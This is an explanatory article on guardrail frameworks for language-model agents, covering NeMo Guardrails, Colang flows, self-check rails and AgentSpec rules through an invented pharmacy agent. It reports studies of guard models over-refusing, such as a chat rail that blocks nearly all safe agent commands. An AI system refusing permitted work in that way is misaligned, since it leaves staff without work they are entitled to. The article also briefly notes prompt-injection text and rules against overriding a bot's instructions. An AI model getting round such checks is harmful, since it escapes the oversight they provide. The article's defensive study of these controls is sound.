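# Guardrail frameworks for language-model agents: what NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and output validators enforce

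## What a guardrail framework does

A guardrail framework is software that runs outside a language model and checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions against rules a developer has written. When something breaks a rule, the framework blocks it, changes it, refers it to a person or has the model try again. Companies use these frameworks to keep a customer-service bot on topic, to stop personal data from leaking, or to hold a payment until someone approves it. NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in 2023. OpenAI, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, now offer their own guardrails.

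An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads, plans, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it has an answer. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can send an e-mail as well as write one, so its guardrails have to cover actions too.

### The agent loop and where software can step in

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs an agent that answers questions from its staff. The agent has two tools, one for searching research papers and one for sending e-mail. A pharmacist asks whether a certain supplement helps with sleep and wants a note about it for the other branches. The search finds one relevant study, an observational study of 40 adults that compared people who already took the supplement with people who did not. The users reported sleeping 20 minutes more than the non-users. The agent has no other evidence, and its draft says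 "This supplement makes adults sleep longer."

The study doesn't support that sentence. People who buy a sleep supplement may differ from people who don't in other ways that affect their sleep, and 40 self-reports are a small sample.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes the loop formally. At step $i$ the agent is in a state $s_i$, which sums up what it has observed so far. Given the user's instruction $u$ and that state, the model picks an action, $a_i = \Delta(u, s_i)$. The action yields an observation, which the agent uses to build its next state $s_{i+1}$, and the cycle repeats. The sequence of states and actions is called the agent's trajectory. For the pharmacy agent, the first action is a search, the observation is the text of the study, and the next action might be an e-mail.

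A tool call is a request to run a function, such as one that searches for information or sends an e-mail. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software around the model carries it out, and a guardrail can intervene between these two steps.

A check can go at five places in the agent's loop: the pharmacist's message before the model receives it, the text that retrieval brings in, the tool call that the model proposes, the result that the tool returns, and the final answer before it reaches the pharmacist. NeMo Guardrails calls its checks rails, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* has them at all five places, plus a further type that steers the conversation in between. Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four intervention points, with no separate one for retrieved text. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a format for writing agent policies that work across frameworks, has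 eight, because it adds the agent's start-up, its shutdown, and the moments before and after each model call. These schemes are more similar than they look. The pharmacy agent's papers arrive through its search tool, so for this agent retrieved text is a tool result.

What a guardrail covers depends on which of these places the developer uses. The draft about the supplement can leave the system as the final answer or in the body of an e-mail, and a check on final answers does not cover the e-mail. Microsoft's Foundry documentation describes an agent with controls on user input and output but none on tool calls, so whatever the agent sends to a tool goes out unscanned. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that in a chain of several agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final output. It recommends putting validation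 next to the tool that creates the side effect. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* instead runs checks before and after every model call, including calls in the middle of a task.

Even a check on every tool call can miss some of an agent's actions, because agent code can start other programs or open network connections directly. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

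### Rule, check and response

A guardrail consists of a rule, a check of whether a message or action meets the rule, and a response to any that fail.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification includes an example rule that would suit the pharmacy chain unchanged. It forbids an e-mail agent from writing to anyone outside the company. Just before a tool call, the check reads the recipient's address in the proposed e-mail. If the address is external, the verdict is "deny" and the e-mail is not sent. The developer writes the rule once, and the same files give the same verdict in Python and Node programs. The rule restricts only who receives the e-mail, so the pharmacy agent could still send its note about the supplement to a colleague.

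Guardrails can respond in less blunt ways than denying an action. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes a filter for personal data that can remove a credit-card number, mask all but its last four digits, replace it with a scrambled code (a hash), or stop with an error. The same page shows how to make an agent wait for human approval before it sends an e-mail but let it run searches without approval. In OpenAI's version, the run records an interruption instead of the tool's result and returns a saved state. A person then approves or rejects the call, possibly hours later, and the same run resumes from that state.

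A guardrail can also give the model feedback on what went wrong and let it try again. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this feedback helps. The system checks each proposed tool call against a written policy. When a call fails, the agent receives either a bare refusal or the rule it broke and a hint. The explanation reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls and raised task success for four of the five models tested.

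Developers also have to decide what happens when the check itself fails. Both Microsoft and OpenAI recommend that the system "fail closed", meaning that the action does not run if the policy engine crashes or the human reviewer never replies.

### Code checks and model judges

Some checks are ordinary code, which can compare an address with a list, add up the day's payments or search a text for a pattern. Others use a model judge, which is a language model or trained classifier that assesses whether the material meets the rule. Its assessment can be wrong. LangChain describes code checks as fast, predictable and cheap but liable to miss subtle violations, and model-based checks as better at interpreting meaning but slower and more expensive.

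Its sample code shows the difference between a keyword filter and a model-based check. The filter rejects any request that contains "hack", "exploit" or "malware". It gives the same result every time, but it would reject a pharmacist's request for a hack for opening blister packs. The model-based check sends the agent's finished answer to a second model, asks for the single word "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", and replaces the answer with a refusal if the word is "UNSAFE". This check would probably allow an answer to the pharmacist, but nobody can know in advance how the second model will classify a given answer.

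A predictable check can therefore still be inaccurate, and a judge that handles language well may still handle actions badly. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool use, gives the example of a command that deletes everything on a disk. Llama Guard, a Meta classifier for harmful content, classifies the command by the text around it, but the decisive fact is that the deletion can't be undone. Code can easily recognise the plain form of that command.

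Many real rules need both code and a judge. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles e-mail and payments. Code can check a daily cap on the money sent to one recipient using arithmetic. For a rule against e-mailing personal data to unapproved recipients, code can look up the recipient, but a judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data.

### Guardrails and trained behaviour

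Training already gives models some restraint. Rebedea et al. (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, distinguish guardrails that a provider embeds in a model during training from programmable ones, which are defined by a developer, readable by people and usable with different models. Embedded guardrails cover far more situations than anyone could write rules for. But according to Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, they give only statistical assurance, because training data cover a small fraction of what users will do, and trained models also refuse harmless requests. The pharmacy chain also could not retrain a commercial model to learn which addresses belong to its branches. An external guardrail can hold that list and catch some of the trained model's remaining mistakes.

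The system prompt, which gives the model written instructions, is separate from its training but is not a guardrail in this sense. The chain could include "never e-mail anyone outside the company" in the system prompt, and the agent would mostly comply. But the model receives that instruction in the same stream as the user's messages, the retrieved papers and any text an attacker has planted in them, so Microsoft calls system prompts useful but not enforceable. By contrast, a check on the recipient's address does not depend on whether the model follows its instructions.

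### What "enforce" can mean

Guardrail documentation uses "enforce" to mean either guaranteeing that a rule holds in every case or detecting violations with some rate of error.

Ray defines the guarantee by two conditions on a gate, which is a check that decides on an action before it takes effect. The gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never interferes with an agent that keeps to the policy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound. A gate can meet both conditions only for certain rules, and only where something can determine without error whether the rule's conditions hold. For example, a gate can check without error whether the recipient's address is on the staff list, but not whether the e-mail overstates the evidence, at least while a model has to judge that.

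Sankar and colleagues ran a test of the first sort. They wrote their policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and ran five models from the Qwen family on a benchmark for tool-using agents. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guardrail and none with it. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policy that blocks calls also defines which ones are forbidden, so the count would not reveal a missing rule. The more informative result is that adding the guardrail did not significantly change task success when the agent received feedback.

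When a rule relies on a model judge, the developer has to trade missed violations against wrongful blocks. Ray shows that for a given judge and a tolerated rate of misses, there is a minimum rate of wrongful blocks that no wrapper using the same information can get below. That minimum can be high in practice. Ray scored 132 instructions with 23 judges and set each judge's threshold to keep misses at or below 5 percent. All 23 thresholds blocked every instruction. The sample contained only 35 violations, and a calibration method that has to be reliable with so few must be very cautious, so the result reflects the sample as much as the judges. In a live test, a small judge that checked an agent's calls cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it also blocked 78 percent of the calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25 to 18 percent.

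Ramnauth and colleagues write that guardrails "detect and mitigate, but rarely guarantee safety". That seems right for guardrails that rely on model judges, but too pessimistic for a check on an e-mail address.

### False positives and misses

A false positive is a permitted message or action that the guardrail blocks, and a miss is a forbidden one that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted cases that the guardrail blocks, and the miss rate is the share of forbidden cases that it lets through.

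Because violations are usually rare, a developer needs more than the two rates to estimate what share of alarms will be false in daily use. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go off course, compares a guard that matches patterns with a model judge. The pattern guard caught 86 percent of the violations but also flagged 78 percent of the harmless cases. The judge caught 95.4 percent and flagged 5.6 percent. Violations made up 8.1 percent of the test set. For 1,000 cases, 81 of them violations, these rates give the following results.

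| Guard | Violations caught | Violations missed | False positives | Permitted cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 70 | 11 | 717 | 202 |
| Model judge | 77 | 4 | 51 | 868 |

The judge raises 128 alarms, of which 77, or about 60 percent, are correct. The pattern guard raises 787, of which 70, or 9 percent, are correct, and a person reviewing them would soon stop reading them. If violations became even rarer, the judge's alarms would also be correct less often, even if the judge didn't change. At 1 violation in 100 cases, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

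Published error rates do not transfer easily from one setting to another. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, under 2 percent. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guardrail models, found that Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content far more readily than they let unsafe content through, and calls the over-refusal severe. These findings need not conflict, because the papers used different test material and perhaps different versions of Llama Guard. The pharmacy chain could not rely on either result, because its staff ask about overdoses and poisons as part of the job. It would have to measure the rates on their questions.

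Whether it is worse to block a legitimate action or allow a bad one depends on the action. If the guardrail wrongly blocks a search, the pharmacist loses a minute, but an e-mail it wrongly allows reaches forty inboxes and can't be recalled. This is a reason to set different thresholds for the two tools, or to let the search run freely and have a person approve the e-mail.

### Four kinds of guardrail

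Guardrail frameworks differ mainly in what their rules cover, and many products combine several kinds. Dialogue guardrails control the course of a conversation, such as which topics the agent discusses and what it says next. NeMo Guardrails is the main example. Policy guardrails check an agent's proposed action against stated conditions before the action runs. AgentSpec does this with rules that users write in its own small language. Format guardrails require an output to match a schema, which is a formal description of the fields, types and values it may contain. Reask guardrails send an output that fails a check back to the model with the error message and request a new one. The Guardrails AI library offers this alongside its output checks.

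## Dialogue rails: NeMo Guardrails and Colang

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source Python library that sits between a chatbot's users and its language model. Its main component is a dialogue manager, a program that tracks the state of a conversation and picks the next step. Customer-service bots used dialogue managers long before language models. Their designers drew up a closed list of intents, such as "cancel card" or "ask for balance", and scripted a reply to each. This gave them tight control, but it took a lot of work, and the bots could do little with requests outside the list. With NeMo Guardrails, Rebedea et al. wanted to keep that control where a developer asks for it and let a language model handle everything else.

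The developer writes the scripted part in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python-like code. A Colang script consists mainly of canonical forms and flows. A canonical form is a short phrase that stands for the meaning of a message, such as "ask about refund". It works like an intent, except that a model generates it for each message and can produce a phrase the developer never listed. A flow sets the steps the library takes in the dialogue when a message with a certain meaning arrives.

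### A flow for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants two things. Questions about whether a product works should always trigger a search of the research papers, and questions about a patient's dose should always go to a person. In Colang 1.0 the script could look like this:

```text
define user ask about evidence for a product
  "Does this supplement help with sleep?"
  "Is there any research on this cream?"
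  "Has anyone tested these tablets?"
```

define user ask for a patient's dose
  "How many of these should a ten-year-old take?"
  "What's the maximum per day for an adult?"
  "Can she double the dose tonight?"

define bot refer to duty pharmacist
  "Please ring the duty pharmacist about doses."

define flow product evidence
  user ask about evidence for a product
  $study = execute search_papers
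  bot summarise the evidence

define flow patient dose
  user ask for a patient's dose
  bot refer to duty pharmacist
```

The quoted lines under each `define user` are sample messages, which the library stores in a searchable index. `search_papers` is an ordinary Python function that the chain's developer supplies. NeMo Guardrails calls such a function an action.

Suppose a pharmacist types "Do these capsules actually do anything for sleep?" and none of the samples has that wording. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the library handles the message in three stages.

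The library first finds the canonical form of the new message. It searches the stored samples for the five closest to the message and puts them, with their canonical forms, into a prompt. The prompt also contains general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation so far. The model then continues the pattern and should write "ask about evidence for a product".

Next the library looks for a flow that begins with that canonical form. It finds one, so the model doesn't choose what happens next. The flow calls for `search_papers`, so the library runs the function, waits for it to return the study, and then looks for the next step, which is "summarise the evidence". The library continues until no steps are left.

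In the last stage, the library looks up sample bot messages close in meaning to "summarise the evidence" and adds any it finds to another prompt. If the chain has also given it a folder of reference documents, the library adds relevant passages from them. The model then writes the reply, which could well be "This supplement makes adults sleep longer."

The flow worked as designed by forcing a search that the model might have skipped, but it has no step that checks the answer's claims.

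### What code decides and what the model decides

The pharmacist's other request, a note for the branches, fits neither flow. In that case, the library puts the five most similar flows into a prompt as examples and asks the model to propose the next step. Rebedea et al. give the example of a travel bot with a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer wants a flight, the model should create a similar flow for flights, which saves the travel company a good deal of scripting. In the pharmacy, unless the developer writes a flow for notes, the model picks the next step for a request that could end in an e-mail to forty branches.

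The library uses priority numbers to put the developer's flows first. Flows have priority 1 by default, and the built-in flow that prompts the model for a next step has priority 0.9, so it runs only when no other flow supplies one.

| Step | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|
| Find the five closest sample messages | Code, using a similarity search |
| Name the canonical form | Language model |
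| Follow a flow that matches it | Code |
| Choose a step when no flow matches | Language model |
| Run `search_papers` | Code |
| Word the reply | Language model, unless the developer has fixed the text |

Code controls the middle of this process, but it acts on a label produced by a model. If the pharmacist asks "Would two capsules be too many for a ten-year-old?" and the model labels that as a question about evidence, the library runs the wrong flow without raising an error, and the question never reaches the duty pharmacist. Rebedea et al. set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero for the canonical form and the next step, and use a higher setting only for the wording of the reply. A zero temperature makes the same message more likely to get the same label each time, though the label can still be wrong.

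### How often the model found the right label in 2023

Rebedea et al. measured this with a dataset of messages from bank customers. They turned the dataset's 77 intents into canonical forms, wrote a simple flow for each, and tested the result on 231 messages, at most three per intent.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the best model listed, produced exactly the right canonical form for 77 percent of the messages when the index held all the available samples. The figure fell to 65 percent with three samples per intent and 50 percent with one. A developer who writes only one example for each kind of message, as people tend to do in a first version, could therefore expect half of the messages to get the wrong label.

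OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo did much worse on the same test, at 38 percent. Much of the gap arose because the model tended to phrase canonical forms in its own way, and a flow written for "ask about refund" does not match "enquire about getting money back". When the researchers accepted any phrase close enough in meaning to the right one, the score rose to 73 percent. However, someone then has to decide how close is close enough, and a loose threshold will send some messages into the wrong flows.

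With text-davinci-003, the next step was right 83 percent of the time and the label 77 percent, so several messages with imperfect labels evidently still led to the right step. With only 231 messages, each percentage is uncertain by about five points either way, and the models are long obsolete, so these figures don't predict how a system would perform today. The dependence on sample messages remains, however, because it comes from the design.

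The library can't send the three prompts to the model together because each stage depends on the result of the one before. Rebedea et al. put the cost and delay at about three times those of a plain model call, and said they were looking for ways to merge the stages into a single call.

### The library in 2026

Colang flows are now one part of a much larger product. A message passes first through input rails, which can allow, alter or reject it, and then through retrieval rails if the application looks up documents. The Colang flows, now called dialog rails, come next. Execution rails check the actions that flows call, and output rails check the reply. A developer can switch on input and output rails without writing any flows. The library includes 36 built-in rails, many of which send the text to another company's checking service or to a classifier such as Llama Guard.

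Colang comes in two versions. The pharmacy script above is in version 1.0, where every definition starts with `define`. Version 2.0 drops that word and lets a flow take parameters, as a function does. In NVIDIA's *Guardrail Flows*, for example, the check on incoming messages is a flow that receives the user's text as `$input_text`. NVIDIA supports both versions, so developers do not have to rewrite their 1.0 flows.

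The original engine, LLMRails, runs everything described so far. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0 added a faster engine called IORails, which at first supported only a few safety checks and had to be switched on by the developer. In newer releases, the recommended way of starting the library automatically uses IORails if the developer's configuration allows it. Otherwise, it falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason.

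IORails is fast because it skips Colang. It directly calls the checking function for each check the developer has switched on, without the event loop. It can also start the main model while the input checks are still running and discard the answer if a check blocks the message, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. This shortens the wait for most harmless messages but wastes some model calls. Speculative generation doesn't work for replies that stream to the user word by word. It also doesn't work with a check that rewrites the message, because the model would start from the unedited text.

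The IORails engine leaves out most of what made NeMo Guardrails unusual. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the engine doesn't run dialogue flows, custom actions or retrieval rails, and it keeps no record of the conversation between turns. On this engine, the library has no canonical forms and only filters the model's input and output.

IORails also drops some of the filters. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 checks on outgoing text, and IORails can run 29 of them. Six of the other seven need the passages that the application retrieved, and one needs the prompt behind the last answer. The seven are mostly fact-checking and hallucination rails, which test an answer against a source or against other answers from the same model. A pharmacy chain that wants its supplement answers checked against the study therefore has to keep using the slower engine.

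NVIDIA now lets a developer attach a check to a particular tool, but only on the IORails engine. The check runs on each call to that tool or on each result. It can be a text pattern, a model judge, or a condition in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing tests such as "the recipient's address ends in the company's domain". The chain could use such a condition to keep its e-mails inside the company. But neither engine can run all of a configuration that contains both a per-tool check and a dialogue flow, so the library stops with an error at start-up. The chain would have to give up either its flows or the per-tool check, or write the address test as a Python action and have a flow call it before the e-mail goes out.

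An error at start-up is better than a false pass. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe fixes for two cases in which a check that had not really run counted as a pass. In one, the library could not parse a content-safety model's answer and treated the message as safe. In the other, a developer could ask the server to run a type of rail that didn't apply to the message, and the server returned a passing result. Both cases now produce errors. IORails also fails closed if a checking function crashes.

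### Self-check rails

Many things a company wants to forbid are hard to put into a flow because they can come up in any conversation. NeMo Guardrails handles these with self-check rails. A developer writes a policy in plain English, and the library sends it to a language model with the message and a yes-or-no question. If the model outputs "yes", the library blocks the message and returns a refusal, which the developer can reword.

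One example policy from NVIDIA forbids users from using abusive language, sharing personal information, sending code and asking the bot to forget its rules, among other things. It ends with the question of whether the library should block the message. The output version checks the bot's reply in the same way. Since version 0.24.0, a developer can set up several self-check rails, each with its own policy and model, and the library runs them in order until one blocks.

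Rails are appealing because anyone who can write a staff handbook can write one. The pharmacy chain's lawyers could add the line "do not overstate what the research shows" without asking a programmer. But the line might not work, because the basic output prompt in NVIDIA's documentation gives the judge only the bot's reply. If the reply were "This supplement makes adults sleep longer", the judge could not tell that the evidence was one observational study of 40 people, and it might reasonably approve the reply.

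NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* warns that the example prompts are only a starting point and need further evaluation before production use. The results below suggest that developers should heed this warning.

### The 2023 moderation test

Rebedea et al. tested earlier versions of these rails, one that checked the user's message and one that checked the reply, with 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. They took the harmful prompts from a collection of attacks on language models, choosing from those that human raters had marked as most successful.

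Without rails, gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93 percent of the harmful prompts. With both rails, the figure rose to close to 99 percent, but the system also blocked 2 percent of the helpful prompts. On samples of 100, that means about six more harmful prompts were stopped and two helpful ones were blocked. The older text-davinci-003, which had far less safety training, improved much more. It refused 24 percent of the harmful prompts by itself and 97 percent with both rails, though the system also blocked 5 percent of the helpful ones. Most of the improvement came from the check on the user's message, which raised the figure to 87 percent on its own.

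So the rails helped most with the model that needed them most. Rebedea et al. similarly advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety. The 2 percent figure is less useful than it looks because the helpful prompts were everyday, unsuspicious requests. The test has no group of alarming but legitimate questions, such as those the pharmacy staff ask about overdoses.

### The same kind of rail on agent actions

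A self-check rail reads text, so a developer could also use it to check an agent's proposed actions, which are written as text. Chenglin Yang, an independent researcher, tested this in *AgentTrust* (2026) with the self-check input rail, which normally reads a user's message. Yang used a custom prompt to ask the model DeepSeek-V3 whether each action was safe. The test covered 300 actions an agent might take on a computer, such as deleting a file or installing a package, each labeled allow, warn or block.

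The rail blocked every action it should have, but it also blocked 128 of 133 safe actions, a false-positive rate of 96.2 percent. The blocked actions included routine commands such as `git status`, which only lists the changed files in a project. Overall, the rail classified 44.7 percent of actions correctly, compared with the 43 percent it would have scored by blocking everything. On a second set of 630 actions, the false-positive rate was 98.4 percent.

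Yang argues that the result is not a matter of tuning, because NVIDIA designed its input rails for chat, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. The point about chat is plausible, since a user can rephrase a refused question, whereas an agent that can't list files can't do its job. But the claim about tuning goes further than the evidence. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V3 also judged the actions without NeMo Guardrails, using a separate short prompt, and its false-positive rate was 7.5 percent, so the model could evidently tell safe commands from dangerous ones. The difference must lie in the custom prompt or in how the rail turned the model's answer into a verdict. Yang reports only one set-up, and a better prompt might have removed much of the problem.

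The result also calls for caution because AgentTrust is a competing guardrail, and its author wrote the test actions and assigned the labels. The comparison doesn't cover the separate model-judged check for tool calls that NVIDIA now offers, which is a more natural choice for this task. The result is good evidence that a developer can't apply a chat rail to actions unchanged and expect it to work, but poor evidence of how well NeMo Guardrails can handle actions when configured for them.

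The 7.5 percent reflects mistakes that a capable judge makes even with a workable prompt. DeepSeek-V3 tended to flag routine but unusual commands, such as copying files to a staging server, where developers test software before release. It had no way of knowing which servers the project allowed. A new team member would have the same difficulty, and the remedy in both cases is probably to include such local facts in the instructions.

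### How reliably models apply a written policy

Putting local facts and rules into the instructions only helps if the model applies them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do in *SafePyramid*. They built 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialist advice, and wrote three policies for each. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 different rules. Given a conversation and a policy, a model must list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually about six.

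The three policies get harder. The first has about 16 rules, each of which stands alone. About half are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but not anything that happened in it. The second policy adds rules that change the effect of others. An exception can excuse something that a basic rule forbids, and a condition can forbid something that would otherwise be allowed. For example, a pharmacy's policy might forbid staff to discuss a named patient, make an exception for emergencies, and require a record whenever someone uses the exception. The third policy has the same structure but uses invented terms defined in the text, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

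The scores are the percentage of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules:

| Model | Policy presented | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Whole | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
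| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two strongest of the ten general models tested, scored almost the same on this measure. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a model built to apply policies that a developer supplies.

These figures make the models look worse than they are, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96 percent of the time would get all of them right in only about 52 percent of cases, if its mistakes were independent. That is close to GPT-5.5's result on the easiest policies. A self-check rail has an easier task, since it only has to decide whether to block. The pharmacist doesn't need the rail to cite the right rule, but the person who has to explain the refusal or fix the policy does.

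The drop from the first policy to the second is harder to explain away. Real policies have many exceptions, and Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because a single phrase resembled it, even though other parts of the conversation showed that it didn't hold. With separate rules, models often made the mistake of reacting to a keyword. GPT-5.5 sometimes counted a rule as broken when the chatbot had only reported a forbidden claim, or had denied it. This is awkward for the pharmacy chain, which wants its agent to write sentences like "some websites say this supplement cures insomnia, but there is no evidence for that."

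The benchmark's labels are a weakness. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and three models decided by majority vote which rules each conversation broke. Human experts checked a random sample and agreed in more than 90 percent of cases. That rate is respectable, but the harder policies have about 30 rules, so even a small share of wrong labels would prevent a perfect score. Label errors may therefore explain part of the gap between the models' scores and 100 percent, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 54 percent to 13.

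When the policy had exceptions, presenting the rules one at a time raised the specialised model's score from 2.0 to 42.3 percent, and it helped GPT-5.5 too. The researchers also picked out the context relevant to each rule, which did part of the models' work for them. Still, the result suggests using several self-check rails with short policies, each containing one rule and its exceptions, instead of one rail with the whole handbook. Each rail adds a model call, so with 30 rules it would again make sense to look for those that ordinary code can check.

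Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether a judge applies the policy it is given. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy. The conversations were now permitted, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model about half the size, changed it in 64 percent, and in 82 percent when it could reason before answering.

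They also shuffled the rules, which should make no difference, but DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent. Qwen3-4B's accuracy held steady when it reasoned first, though some of its individual verdicts still changed. Li and colleagues ran these tests to motivate their own guard model. The models they tested are small, so the numbers may not hold for the large models that a company could use as judges. Still, the results suggest that some guards rely heavily on a general sense of what looks harmful and only partly on the rules they receive. If the pharmacy chain deleted a rule against discussing poisons because its staff need to ask about them, such a judge might still refuse their questions.

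## Policy rules on actions: AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small language for setting conditions on an agent's actions, with a program that tests those conditions while the agent runs. Wang and colleagues posted the AgentSpec paper as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in April 2026 in the proceedings of ICSE, a software-engineering conference. Ordinary code applies the rules, and no model has to read them, so if the pharmacy chain deleted a rule, the rule would stop having any effect.

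AgentSpec is designed to let each organisation set its own limits on agents. In the paper's example, an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself would be unsafe in a hospital that requires human oversight, but a research laboratory might allow it in order to speed up trials.

GuardAgent, a 2024 system with a similar aim, is a language-model agent that protects another agent by generating code to enforce safety rules supplied by users. Wang and colleagues object that developers have to implement it separately for each agent. AgentSpec uses one rule language for all agents, though developers still have to write the functions that connect the rules to a particular agent's tools.

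### The parts of a rule

An AgentSpec program consists of one or more rules. Each rule has five keywords in a fixed order.

| Keyword | What the developer writes after it |
|---|---|
| `rule` | A unique name |
| `trigger` | One event |
| `check` | Any number of predicates, or none |
| `enforce` | One or more enforcements |
| `end` | Nothing, since this closes the rule |

The trigger is the event that causes AgentSpec to check the rule. The language has three general events: `state_change` (the agent's state differs from the previous one), `before_action` (an action is about to run) and `agent_finish` (the agent ends its task). Developers can add narrower events for their own field, such as `pour` for a household robot, `rain_started` for a driving system, or `PythonREPL` for a coding agent, which occurs when the agent is about to run Python code.

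A predicate is a function that returns true or false. The language supplies only `True`, `False` and `!` for "not", and the developer provides all other predicates.

Four enforcements are available:

| Enforcement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `user_inspection` | The agent pauses, and a person either permits the action or ends the task |
| `llm_self_examine` | The model receives a notice that it has broken the rule and plans a different action |
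| `invoke_action` | The software runs an action that the developer chose in advance |
| `stop` | The task ends |

Wang and colleagues explain the language with a request to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so the payment should go through without interruption. But the agent might pick a different Bob, such as a new employee. Their rule has the trigger `Transfer`, the predicate `!is_to_family_member` and the enforcement `user_inspection`. It lets payments to the son go through immediately and makes the agent ask the user before paying anyone outside the family.

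### When a rule fires

Formally, a rule $r$ is a triple $(\eta_r, \mathcal{P}_r, \mathcal{E}_r)$ of an event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcements. Let $u$ be the user's request and $\tau_i$ the trajectory up to step $i$. The agent violates the rule at step $i$ if the event $\eta_r$ occurs and

$$p(u, \tau_i) = \text{true} \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{P}_r.$$

For an event that precedes an action, the predicates can also read the planned action.

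The `check` part therefore describes the forbidden case. A developer who treats it as a test the action must pass will write the rule backwards. Without its exclamation mark, the rule about Bob would hold up payments to the family and let payments to strangers through.

Every predicate in a `check` must be true, so a `check` cannot express "or". To query payments that are either large or to a stranger, a developer would write two rules with the same enforcement. A rule with no predicates fires every time its event occurs.

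AgentSpec allows any action that no rule forbids. A developer who wants to block tool calls by default can write a rule on `before_action` that stops any call to a tool not on an approved list.

The predicates receive the whole trajectory, so one could test whether the agent searched for papers before it wrote an e-mail. The developer would have to program that test because AgentSpec has no words for "before" or "since". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents a system made for temporal rules.

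AgentSpec enforces a rule by changing the agent's trajectory. `stop` replaces the planned action with "finish". For self-examination, AgentSpec creates an artificial observation, $\omega_r$, which reports that the agent has violated rule $r$. The model forms a new state $s_i'$ from this observation and plans a corrective action, $a_c = \Delta(u, s_i')$, while still trying to fulfil the user's request.

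Wang and colleagues describe a system that re-evaluates the situation after each action, but their formal definition doesn't specify whether a corrective action must pass the rules before it runs. An implementation should check the corrective action as it did the original, because a model that has just broken one rule may well break another.

### Inside LangChain's loop

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, where the function `iter_next_step` runs the agent's loop. AgentSpec intercepts the loop at three points, one for each general event. LangChain produces an `AgentAction` when the model has proposed an action but it hasn't run yet, an `AgentStep` when the action has returned a result, and an `AgentFinish` when the model has its final answer.

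At start-up, a parser converts the rules into a structure the program can use. At each of the three points, AgentSpec finds the rules whose event has just occurred, evaluates their predicates and carries out the enforcements of any rule whose predicates hold. The developer does not have to change the agent's core logic.

The same approach should work in other frameworks that have a similar place to intervene, such as the function that handles an agent's tool calls in Microsoft's AutoGen.

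The `agent_finish` event lets a rule cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls. The `stop` enforcement is of little use there because, by its formal definition, it only ends the task, which is already ending. To improve the answer, a developer would have to use self-examination or a predefined action.

### Two rules for the pharmacy's e-mail

The pharmacy chain wants to keep its e-mails inside the company, and it wants a person to look at any health advice that goes to many branches. If the agent's e-mail tool has the name `SendEmail`, the rules could look like this:

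```text
rule @company_only
trigger SendEmail
check
  !all_recipients_are_staff
enforce
  stop
end

rule @inspect_branch_mailing
trigger SendEmail
check
  more_recipients_than(5)
  mentions_health_effect
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

These rules do nothing until a programmer has written the three functions they name. In simplified Python, the last could be:

```python
def mentions_health_effect(user_input, trajectory):
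    text = trajectory.planned_action["body"].lower()
    return any(word in text for word in ["sleep", "pain", "blood pressure"])
```

The pharmacist now asks for the note about the supplement. The model proposes a call to `SendEmail` with forty branch addresses and the sentence "This supplement makes adults sleep longer." LangChain produces an `AgentAction`, and AgentSpec evaluates both rules before the email is sent.

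All forty addresses are on the staff list, so `all_recipients_are_staff` returns true. The exclamation mark negates this, so `@company_only` does not fire. The other rule fires because there are more than five addresses and the text contains the word "sleep". The agent pauses and shows the e-mail to the pharmacist, who can approve the e-mail or end the task.

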